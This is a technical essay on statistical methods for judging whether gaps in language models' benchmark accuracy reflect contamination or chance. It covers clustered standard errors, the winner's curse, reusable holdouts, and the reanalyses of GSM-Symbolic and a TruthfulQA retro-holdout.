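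Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, saw this kind of dependence in a Kaggle machine-learning competition. They repeatedly split the competition's private test data in half at random and compared the top 50 submissions' scores on the two halves. In each split, most of the submissions did better on the same half. Neither half had leaked, so this shared pattern came from the split and the similarity of the submissions.

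Averaging the gaps within each company would reduce the dependence between closely related models, but models from different companies would still be tested on the same questions. A stronger design pairs results by problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon test this way to compare a model trained on contaminated data with one trained on clean data. It avoids a paired t-test because success rates on many problems are close to 0% or 100%, which makes the differences far from normally distributed. This design requires the problems to be independent, but not the models. Researchers have also used the Wilcoxon test and Holm's correction on GSM-Symbolic.

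### Resampling models or items in AusClinBench

AusClinBench contains 142 questions, 30 public and 112 held out. Pooled accuracy was 68.3% on the public questions and 72.0% on the held-out ones. On average, models scored 3.8 points lower on the public questions, and only seven of the 28 models scored higher on them. Epstein gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 6.3 points for the average gap and concludes that the public questions are not easier for the models.

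The interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples the models. Each repetition draws 28 models with replacement from the original 28 and averages their gaps, always using the same 30 public items. The interval therefore shows how much the average gap might change with a different selection of similar models. It is probably too narrow even for that purpose, because the 28 models come from only nine companies and eight are from Anthropic.

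Resampling models does not account for chance in which 30 items were public. If those items happened to be slightly harder than the rest, they were harder in every resample. Adding more models would narrow the interval without making the comparison between public and held-out items more certain.

Single items can have a large effect. All 28 models got one held-out immunisation question wrong, mostly by giving a rule that had since changed. If that question had replaced an average one in the public set, public accuracy would have been about 2.3 points lower. A public question about rheumatic fever had an outdated answer key, and correcting it raised the number of models marked right from 8 to 18 and pooled accuracy on the public set by about 1.2 points.

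Resampling items would show whether these 28 models are likely to have a similar gap on other questions of the same kinds. Each repetition would draw 30 public and 112 held-out items with replacement, keeping all the models' answers to an item together. Epstein did this for a different comparison, between 20 questions on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health and 117 others, after allowing for subject. The interval for that difference ran from −7.5 to +15.2 points. Adjusting its width for 30 public items suggests a margin of roughly 10 points either side of the public gap of −3.8, so the interval for the public gap would easily include zero.

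The sign test has the same weakness. Seven positive gaps out of 28 give p = 0.013 if the models are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, a count at least that uneven would occur by chance 55% of the time. The data therefore do not show that public questions of this kind are harder in general. Epstein also cautions that the comparison is not a test of contamination.

An analyst can generalise to new models and new questions at once by resampling both. Epstein did this when estimating what share of the models' failures came from not recalling a rule.

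### Publishing the best of many

Picking the highest-scoring of many models can inflate the reported score even when every test is sound. Suppose a developer builds 27 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them on a benchmark of 1,000 items. Each score has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the scores are independent, the highest will average about 82.5%, roughly two standard errors above the true accuracy. If the scores have a correlation of 0.71 between variants, the highest will average 81.4%.

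On a fresh holdout set, the chosen variant would score 80% on average. Publishing only the best variant would therefore create an accuracy gap of 1.4 to 2.5 points, even if no variant had been trained on a benchmark item. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in one month before releasing Llama 4, and that Arena let some providers withhold scores they did not like. The researchers, several of whom work for Cohere, a competing developer, recommend banning score retractions and limiting each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time.

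Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tested or how closely related they were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead no longer significant. Their null hypothesis is that none of the developer's variants is truly better than a fixed competitor. The worst case under that hypothesis is that all *k* variants are as good as the competitor, because a lead is then most likely to arise by chance.

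Scale the scores so that each has a standard error of 1. Let *r* be the correlation between variants, *s* the correlation between a variant and the competitor, and *M* the lead of the best variant. Then

Pr(M > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − r))ᵏ]

where G is a normal variable with mean zero and variance 1 + r − 2s. It represents the part of the lead that all the variants share. Given G, the variants' remaining errors are independent, so the *k*th power is the probability that every lead stays below *m*. Averaging over G gives the p-value. Repeating the calculation for different values of *k* and *r* produces a curve showing the largest number of hidden variants the claim can withstand at each correlation.

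Related variants inflate the best score less than independent variants do. When *s* was 0.5, 27 related variants required the same significance threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the assumed value of *r*.

Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard beat the model ranked just below it. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and only three claims passed a one-sided test at the 5% level before any correction for selection. When they assumed 27 hidden variants with a correlation of at least 0.56, their method supported none of the three. For one of the three, the correlations fell outside the range their statistical model can handle. The Bonferroni correction, which needs no assumption about the correlations, still supported that claim.

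The top model led its nearest rival by 2.61 standard errors. With 27 hidden variants, this lead would remain significant only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. On a newer version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant after every correction.

The analyst has to calculate the correlation for the score that the leaderboard ranks. In one set of five related models, the correlation was 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the questions from two benchmarks, but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark had 8.6% of the questions but contributed 91% of the variance of that average, and the models' results were less correlated on it. As with AusClinBench, the result also depends heavily on what the analyst resamples. When Yang and Chen resampled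 whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

Private variants may be more or less alike than the public ones in the study, and the figure of 27 comes from a different leaderboard. The sensitivity curve is still useful because it makes these assumptions explicit. It isn't needed for most neighbouring ranks, where sampling error alone can explain the lead.

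A developer can avoid the winner's curse by choosing a variant on one set of items and scoring it on another. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeat this over many random splits. In each split, they use one part of the items to weight a fixed shortlist of model configurations and the other part to score them. They then average the results over splits and give an interval that allows for uncertainty in both steps. The average estimates the performance of the selection rule, which may differ from that of the single configuration a developer releases.

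### How repeated use wears out a holdout set

Both methods assume that the list of candidates is fixed. But developers often use one model's score to decide what to build next, which lets even a private holdout set gradually influence the models it is meant to test.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the problem with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the holdout set but about 50%, the same as guessing, on fresh data.

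Their remedy, the *reusable holdout*, limits what each query reveals. An algorithm called Thresholdout compares a model's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold with a little random noise added, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering queries.

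The number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of holdout items, provided few of the queries reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result, but with a threshold of 4 points, a reported accuracy could be off by about that much. The experiment's settings were also looser than the mathematical guarantee requires. The theorem allows any initial estimate in place of the training score, so an evaluator could use a model's public benchmark score and reveal the holdout score only when the two scores differed widely.

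Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* for competitions, where only each participant's best result matters. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats that participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A practical version sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best.

To show why this helps, they describe an attack on an ordinary leaderboard for yes-or-no questions. A participant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the vote would score about 61% with no knowledge of the subject. The bias grows as √(k/n) for *k* submissions and *n* items. The Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with the number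 of submissions.

Reusing a holdout set does not always cause severe overfitting. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, they found little overfitting to correct, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's usual system. The few changes among the top ten were well within what chance could produce. After a Bonferroni correction, only two of the other nine submissions differed significantly from the leader.

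A participant with several accounts can get around the Ladder's limit on feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed to keep the error within a given bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

Neither mechanism protects questions that the evaluator sends to a developer's servers. Epstein tested three Anthropic models through a subscription service that offered no control over data collection for individual requests. All 112 held-out questions went through that service, so Epstein cannot guarantee that they will stay out of Anthropic's future training data.

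## Related questions and answers that vary between runs

Fisher's test and the usual standard-error formulas assume that items are independent. This assumption fails when several questions share a passage or a template, or when a multilingual test gives the same problem in ten languages. Such a set contains less information than the same number of independent items, so an analyst who ignores this will usually report standard errors that are too small and find too many significant gaps.

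### Clustered standard errors

Suppose a set of 100 items has 20 passages with five questions each. A model gets all five right for 16 passages and all five wrong for the other four. Its accuracy is 80%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 4 points. But the five answers for each passage are either all right or all wrong, so there are only 20 independent results, and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or 8.9 points.

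Real groups are rarely so uniform. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, which estimates from the data how strongly the scores within a group, or cluster, go together. Let rᵢ be the score on item *i* minus the average score over all *n* items. Then

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ rᵢrⱼ)

where SE is the usual standard error and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items *i* and *j* in the same cluster. The product rᵢrⱼ is positive when the model gets both items right or both wrong, and negative when it gets only one right. If the items in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the formula gives the usual standard error. In the example the products add up to 64, which adds 64/100² = 0.0064 to the usual variance of 0.0016. The square root of the total, 0.008, is again 8.9 points.

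Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Usual SE | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (arithmetic in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage, and its clustered standard error is three times the unclustered one. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, and clustering hardly changes its standard error.

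When one model is tested on two sets that share no clusters, the analyst computes a clustered standard error for each set and combines them as before. Benchmark builders who split questions at random should assign each whole cluster to one set. Otherwise some questions about a passage become public while others stay private, and a model that has seen the passage may do better on both the public and the private questions.

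The *cluster bootstrap* is an alternative that works for almost any statistic. Each repetition draws whole clusters with replacement, keeps all their items and recomputes the gap. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Neither method is reliable with only a few clusters, even if each cluster contains many items.

### What repeated answers remove

A model's answers to a single item also form a cluster. If researchers collect *K* answers to each of *n* items, the variance of the average score is

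(item variance + answer variance/K)/n

The benefit of repeated answers depends on how a model's chance of success varies across items. In Miller's example, where those chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per item cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are used.

Wang found that the chances on real benchmarks fit a distribution with more items near 0 and 1, Beta(p, 1 − p), where *p* is the model's accuracy. Under that distribution, items and answers each contribute half the variance. For 80% accuracy on 100 items, the standard errors in percentage points are:

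| Answers per item | From items | From answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

Four answers to each of 100 items give a standard error of 3.2 points, whereas one answer to each of 400 items would give 2.0. An analyst who treats the 400 answers from the smaller set as independent will also get 2.0, which is too low. Another mistake is to run the same 100 items several times and report only the spread of the scores, which leaves out item noise. Wang criticises the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 computer tasks, for this omission.

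Developers can make a model's answers more repeatable by lowering its *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. On a true-or-false test, a model's chance of a right answer might be spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the answer noise but triples the item variance from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra answers to the same questions can't reduce item variance. Lowering the temperature can also shift the score. If the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 instead, accuracy rises from 67% to 75%.

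When the answer is a single word or letter, Miller suggests recording the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This removes the noise from answers varying between runs without changing the temperature.

### Wang's measurements

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* measured both kinds of noise on many benchmarks, using millions of answers. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and computed the standard error of each difference from the two models' results on the same questions. Where a benchmark had several answers per question, Wang also separated item noise from answer noise. For MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model answered each problem about 1,000 times.

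This separation needs a correction when each question has few answers. Two models with identical abilities will have slightly different averages on each question by chance, and a simple calculation counts those differences as item variance. With five answers per question on MATH500, the uncorrected estimate of item variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

On most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models' accuracies was close to √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error of one model's accuracy. This is expected if question difficulty follows a Beta distribution for which half of each model's per-question variance, p(1 − p), comes from differences in difficulty and half from answers that vary between runs. If two models find the same questions hard, the variance from difficulty cancels in the difference, and the variance from their answers adds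 up to p(1 − p).

Wang also found that answer noise was usually larger than the item noise that remained after pairing. On MATH500, the item part of the standard error was typically less than half the answer part. On HumanEval, averaging many answers reduced the smallest significant lead in a paired comparison from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Temperature changed the proportions, as expected from Miller's argument. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was answer noise at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

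Averaging helps much less when comparing one model's accuracy on a benchmark set and a separate holdout set, because item noise doesn't cancel. If half the variance comes from the items, even unlimited answers per question would reduce the standard error of the gap by only 29%. Wang found a similar reduction for unpaired comparisons on HumanEval, where the standard error fell from about 6 points to 4. Wang studied only tests with right and wrong answers, and did not account for clusters of related questions.

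### Originals and variants as matched pairs

Item noise partly cancels when each holdout item is a variant of a known benchmark item. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on such a holdout. Its questions include 50 variants from each of 100 GSM8k templates, grouped into 50 sets of 100 with one variant of every original in each set. Nearly all the models were set to always choose the most likely next word, so the same question would get the same answer each time. The exceptions were OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which did not offer this setting.

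Most models did worse on the variants. Gemma2-9b, for example, got 87% of the originals right and averaged 79.1% on the 50 variant sets, with a standard deviation of 2.99 points between sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues observed accuracy on the originals that was often more than one standard deviation from the variant average, and usually above it, which they said held for 21 of the 25 models. They suggested contamination as one explanation, and also hypothesised that current language models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

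The standard deviation between sets can also be used to estimate how much of the variation comes from differences between templates. If the questions in each set were independent, scores around 79.1% would have a standard deviation of 4.07 points. The observed standard deviation is only 2.99 points because every set uses the same 100 templates, so differences in difficulty between templates do not contribute to it. The ratio of the two variances (2.99²/4.07²) implies that about 54% of the variation in scores on single questions comes from differences between variants of one template and 46% from differences between templates. With this much clustering, the 5,000 variants measure accuracy on new templates about as precisely as 213 independent questions would.

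If Gemma2-9b had a true accuracy of 79.1% on both originals and variants, the standard error of the gap would depend on how the analyst treats the templates:

| Treatment of the items | SE of the gap | z for a 7.9-point gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,100 independent | 4.1 points | 1.9 | 0.054 |
| Clustered by template, not paired | 4.9 points | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| Clustered by template and paired | 3.0 points | 2.6 | 0.009 |

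Clustering makes the variant score less precise, so the standard error in the second row is larger. But an easy template tends to raise the scores on both its original and its variants. This shared difficulty cancels in the last row, leaving only variation within templates. The originals then act as a 51st set, and the standard error for the gap is 2.99 × √(1 + 1/50), or 3.02 points. Fisher's test, like the first row, doesn't account for clustering or pairing, and here leaving out the pairing matters more.

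The paired calculation treats the 100 templates as fixed. If the true gap varies between templates, an estimate for new templates is less certain. Resampling whole templates, keeping each original with its variants, accounts for this added uncertainty.

Mirzadeh and colleagues instead used a one-sample t-test to check whether the average of the 50 variant scores differs from the original score. Its standard error is the standard deviation between sets divided by √50, which is 0.42 points for Gemma2-9b, so the gap looks almost 19 standard errors wide. The test treats the original score as exact, although it comes from a single set of 100 questions. If the originals were a 51st set of variants, with no exposure and no difference in difficulty, the test would still give a significant result about 78% of the time.

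### Fisher's test on the published scores

The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis applied Fisher's test to each of the 25 models. Four differences were significant at the 5% level. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b did better.

Two of the four significant results rest on scores that look like copying errors. In the published results, Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have the same averages and standard deviations on the variants as their instruction-tuned versions, even though accuracy on the originals differs by 17 points for one pair and 13 for the other. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the models. Gemma-7b scored 47.7% on the variants instead of the published 25.6%, which left almost no gap. Llama3-8b scored 47.4% instead of 74.6%, so it did worse on the variants than on the originals,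 not better. Without these two models, only Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 are significant under Fisher's test, and neither would remain so after Holm's correction for the number of models.

The reanalysis then used Wilcoxon tests to look for a common trend. Since related models tend to have similar results, it used one model from each of seven families. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 with the latest and largest instruction-trained models and 0.078 with the smallest. This is weak evidence of a general decline, and it may be weaker than it looks because all seven models answered the same 100 originals.

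The post also objected to how Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted the spread of scores. They found it striking that scores varied at all when only names and numbers changed, and that the spread grew when added clauses made the questions harder. But a model that sometimes makes arithmetic slips will score differently on different sets, and the variance p(1 − p)/n grows as accuracy falls towards 50%. This explains why the spread grew, but not the full size of the increase. On the hardest version, Gemma2-9b-it averaged 41.8% with a standard deviation of 6.0 points, while 100 independent questions would give 4.9. One possible explanation is that the sets had fewer than 100 questions.

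In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results are not significant under the assumptions of the reanalysis, but rejected those assumptions. They compare a model to a student who can do every primary-school question and no secondary-school ones. On a test with ten of each, the student scores 50% every time, without the variation that the binomial formula predicts. They argue that a true reasoner should likewise either solve a question every time or fail it every time when the names are changed. Gemma2-9b did not behave this way even when only the names changed.

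The student example is a good argument against treating all items as alike, and the paired calculation accounts for their differences. The example doesn't justify the t-test, however, because real models vary within a template. That variation is evidence that a model's method is unreliable, even without a gap. Whether the originals were easier for the model than the variants is a separate question that needs a test that allows for the variation.

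### A mixed-effects model on new runs

The reanalysis had only total scores to work with. Długosz and colleagues collected the answers to every question by running 20 of the 25 models themselves. They left out the four OpenAI models for reasons of cost and access, and Phi-3-small because of technical problems. For each model they fitted a *mixed-effects logistic model*:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + uₜ, with uₜ ~ N(0, σ²)

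Here *p* is the probability of a right answer, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. *V* is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The *random intercept* uₜ is the easiness of template *t*, shared by all questions made from it. These values are assumed to follow a normal distribution, whose spread, σ, is estimated from the data. The *fixed effect* β₁ is the change in log-odds from an original to a variant of the same template. Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives an odds ratio, which is below 1 if the model does worse on variants.

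In the new runs, gemma-2-9b scored 69.0% on the originals and 61.1% on the variants. The mixed model gave an odds ratio of 0.43, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.92, while the two overall accuracies give an odds ratio of 0.71. The mixed model's ratio is further from 1 because it describes the change within a template, and templates differ widely in difficulty. Since σ is about 3.2, a template one standard deviation easier than average has about 24 times the odds of success. An odds ratio of 0.43 lowers a 50% chance of success to 30%, but a 99% chance only to 97.7%. Many templates are so easy or so hard for gemma-2-9b that they barely affect its accuracy gap.

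Długosz and colleagues obtained p-values by drawing templates with replacement 2,000 times and refitting the model to each sample. They had first used a single fit per model with a normal approximation, but some of those fits failed to converge. The two methods led to different conclusions about significance in 14 of 132 cases across all their experiments.

Eight of the 20 models had significant gaps, all with lower accuracy on the variants. After Holm's correction for 20 models, only phi-2's gap remained significant. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%. The next smallest corrected p-value was 0.25.

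### Larger numbers in the variants

The variants may also require harder arithmetic. In the example template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed, the original question has 62 toys in all, but its variants have between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis estimated the effect of larger numbers by testing two models on plain addition. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three of the template's calculations right was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's whole gap of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was 0.8 points. These estimates come from one template, so they don't show how much of the gap across all 100 templates is due to larger numbers.

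Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for this problem. They said they had widened the ranges slightly to get enough variants, but reported that models rarely made mistakes with numbers of that size. In Gemma2-9b-it's solutions, 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8k and 98.3% on the variants. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all the equations right in a four-equation solution is about 2 points lower on the variants. The published gap is 7.9 points.

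Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the questions. The cumulative distributions for originals and variants differ by up to 12 percentage points, with larger numbers in the variants. They report p < 0.001 for this shift, but their test treats every number as independent. The variants all come from the same 100 templates, so the size of the shift is more informative than its p-value.

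To control for it, they added a second fixed effect to the model:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + β₂γ + uₜ

where γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, centred on its average. It rises by about 1 for each extra digit. β₁ now compares originals and variants with the same γ. For the eight models with significant gaps, the results before and after this adjustment were:

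| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio (p) | Adjusted odds ratio (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
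| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |

Four of the eight gaps are no longer significant after the adjustment, but that count overstates how much the numbers explain. On the log-odds scale, the estimated gap falls by about half for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct and by 40% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, but only by about a fifth for gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it, whose p-values were already close to 0.05. For gemma-2-9b and Meta-Llama-3-8B, the adjusted gap is slightly larger.

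The best evidence that arithmetic matters comes from phi-2. When Długosz and colleagues asked it to write a short program and let a computer do the arithmetic, its accuracy was 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, and the gap was no longer significant. For five of the eight models, the gap was not significant with any of four alternative prompts. Some shrinkage was likely anyway, because the follow-up experiments included only models whose gaps had been significant in the first one.

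### Why the counts differ

The two reanalyses used different tests, different runs and different lists of models. The difference in model lists explains none of the difference in results, since Fisher's test found no significant gap for any of the five models that Długosz and colleagues left out. Applying the same tests to both sets of scores can separate the effect of the tests from the effect of the runs. The paired z test here uses the standard deviation between variant sets, as in the Gemma2-9b example.

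| Test | Scores | Models | Significant gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Published | 25 | 4 |
| Paired z | Published | 25 | 10 |
| Fisher | New runs | 20 | 2 |
| Paired z | New runs | 20 | 9 |
| Mixed model | New runs | 20 | 8 |
| Mixed model with Holm's correction | New runs | 20 | 1 |

Most of the difference between four and eight models comes from the choice of test. On the new runs, Fisher's test shows a significant difference only for phi-2 and gemma-2b. The mixed model shows one for six more because it compares each original question with variants of the same template. The paired z test is significant for all eight and also for Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for which the mixed model gives p = 0.078.

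The new runs changed the results for individual models. Accuracy differed from the published figures by up to 22 points on the originals and 27 on the variants, and Phi-2's gap grew from 11.6 to 20.3 points. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the downloadable models had changed since the first study, which did not record exact versions. The apparent copying errors account for some of the largest differences.

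The count by Długosz and colleagues can't support their conclusion that the decline is much less common than Mirzadeh and colleagues implied. In the new runs, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, by 5.3 points on average, while the paired standard error for a typical model was about 3 points. A test with that standard error has roughly a 40% chance of detecting a true gap of 5.3 points. If all 20 models had exactly that gap, about eight would be expected to reach significance, and eight did.

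A general decline of about 5 points is therefore compatible with both reanalyses, but its cause is less clear. Every model answered the same 100 originals, so a chance difference in their difficulty could affect all 20 gaps. The larger numbers in the variants would also lower most scores. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, accuracy on the originals was much closer to the variant average than when they changed the numbers. Either harder arithmetic or memorization of the original calculations could explain that result.

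### Irrelevant details and newer models

The largest drops in the original study came when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a detail to each question that was meant to be irrelevant, such as five of the kiwis being smaller than average. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini's fell by more than 65 points from its GSM8k accuracy. These drops are far too large to be chance, and the ICLR Blogposts reanalysis found that every model did significantly worse than on the original questions.

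A retest in March 2026 examined whether the added details were really irrelevant. It tested GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on ten variants from each of the 100 templates. The original questions with added details were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. The retest computed confidence intervals by resampling whole templates. On all 945 usable questions, accuracy fell by about as much as in the first study. GPT-5.5 then selected the 117 questions whose added details it judged could not reasonably affect the answer. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and no drop was distinguishable from zero.

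Ambiguous questions probably caused much of the drop in the retest, and perhaps in the original study too. But 117 questions are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the filter may have removed difficult questions along with ambiguous ones. Which questions it kept also depended on the judge. Given the same task, GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36%, although the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection.

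## When a gap is evidence of leaked questions

An accuracy gap is good evidence that exposure helped a model only if three claims are true:

1. The gap is too large to be due to chance.
2. A model with no exposure would find the two sets equally hard.
3. The evaluator presented and scored both sets in the same way.

A significance test can provide evidence that a gap isn't due to chance alone, but it can't show that leaked questions caused the gap. Suppose a model has seen none of the questions, and its true accuracy is 80% on the benchmark and 78% on the holdout set. With 10,000 questions in each set, the test will typically give a p-value of about 0.0005.

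Evaluators can score both sets the same way, but equal difficulty is much harder to establish unless the questions were split at random. A random split leaves only chance differences in difficulty, which the significance test already accounts for. If the holdout set was instead written to resemble the benchmark, someone has to show that the two sets are equally difficult, usually by testing people or models that could not have seen the benchmark.

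### A retro-holdout for TruthfulQA

Haimes and colleagues tried to establish all three claims for part of TruthfulQA. Some of the benchmark's questions were filtered by discarding drafts that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. The rest were written later without this filter. That version of GPT-3 is no longer available, so nobody can filter new questions the same way. Haimes and colleagues therefore imitated only the unfiltered questions in the Misconceptions category.

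They called the new set Retro-Misconceptions. For each new question, the writers picked an original at random and imitated its topic and sentence structure. They used no language models, in case these biased the results. They then revised the set until it passed four tests of similarity, each at the 5% level:

- Language models trained only on data from before TruthfulQA's release had to do about equally well on both sets. On a plot of the two accuracies, every such model had to fall inside a 95% confidence band around the diagonal.
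- BERT, a small language model, learned from most of the entries which set they came from, then had to guess for the rest. It passed if its accuracy was close to 50%.
- People saw two original questions and one new one, and tried to pick out the new one. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. GPT-4 took the same test.
- A program converted each entry into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how alike the entries in each set were. It then compared the result with 10,000 random regroupings of the entries.

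| Test | Result | Value if the sets match | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for GPT-NeoX-20B | −1.3 ± 2.8 points | 0 | at least 0.5 |
| Gap for Babbage-002 | −1.2 ± 7.4 points | 0 | at least 0.5 |
| Gap for Davinci-002 | −3.3 ± 8.0 points | 0 | at least 0.5 |
| BERT's accuracy | 53.7 ± 3.3% | 50% | 0.47 |
| People's accuracy | 31.3 ± 7.1% | 33.3% | at least 0.5 |
| GPT-4's accuracy | 28.0 ± 9.0% | 33.3% | at least 0.5 |

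The p-values in the test of meaning were 0.067 for the original questions and 0.935 for the new ones, so the set narrowly passed.

The evaluators scored both sets the same way. They listed the answer options, changed their order between attempts and asked each question at least five times, stopping once one option led the others by three votes. If no option had that lead after 100 attempts, they took the most frequent one.

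Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 newer models and found gaps of up to 16 points. For three models, they compared the gap with results from an earlier experiment in which Deng and colleagues hid a wrong answer option in TruthfulQA questions and asked models to fill it in. A model that reproduces the exact wording has probably seen the question.

| Model | Accuracy gap | Hidden options reproduced exactly |
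|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.1 points | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 11.1 points | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5 points | 15% |

The exact matches are good evidence that these models had seen at least some of the benchmark. But the model with the most matches had the smallest gap. Three models are too few to show a relationship in either direction, as Haimes and colleagues acknowledge.

The paper gives a Fisher p-value for each of the 20 models and marks those below 0.05, but does not report the size of either question set. BERT's accuracy of 53.7%, with a p-value of 0.47, suggests that the two sets have about 120 entries in total, or roughly 60 each. With 60 items per set, the Fisher p-value is roughly 0.03 for a drop from 90% to about 74%, and roughly 0.08 for a drop from 95% to about 84%. Holm's correction for 20 models would require a p-value of at most 0.0025 for the most significant gap. If the sets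 were this small, even a 16-point gap would fail that test unless the model's benchmark score was close to 100%.

### What the similarity tests leave open

Haimes and colleagues argue that because the benchmark and holdout sets are indistinguishable, exposure must explain any significant gap. Their argument requires that the sets came from the same source, or at least that they are equally hard. Passing the tests shows only that the sets could have come from the same source.

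The result for Davinci-002 is hard to interpret because Haimes and colleagues do not define the ± figures in their results, and the figures do not seem to follow one convention. For 230 trials with human participants, one standard error would be 3.1 points, well below the 7.1 in the table. For Davinci-002, ±8.0 points could be one standard error, if each set had 60 items and accuracy was 26%, or the half-width of a 95% interval from larger sets.

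| Meaning of ±8.0 | 95% interval for Davinci-002's gap |
|---|---|
| One standard error | −19.0 to +12.4 points |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | −11.3 to +4.7 points |

If the sign is defined as in the main results, a positive gap means the new questions are harder. On one reading, they could be 12 points harder for Davinci-002, almost as much as GPT-3.5's whole gap. On the other, they could be nearly 5 points harder, more than half of Mistral 7B's gap.

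The narrower ±2.8 for GPT-NeoX-20B doesn't resolve this question, because it probably measures answer noise and omits item noise, which is the larger problem with so few questions. It matches the ±2.84 that Haimes and colleagues report elsewhere for repeated runs of that model on TruthfulQA.

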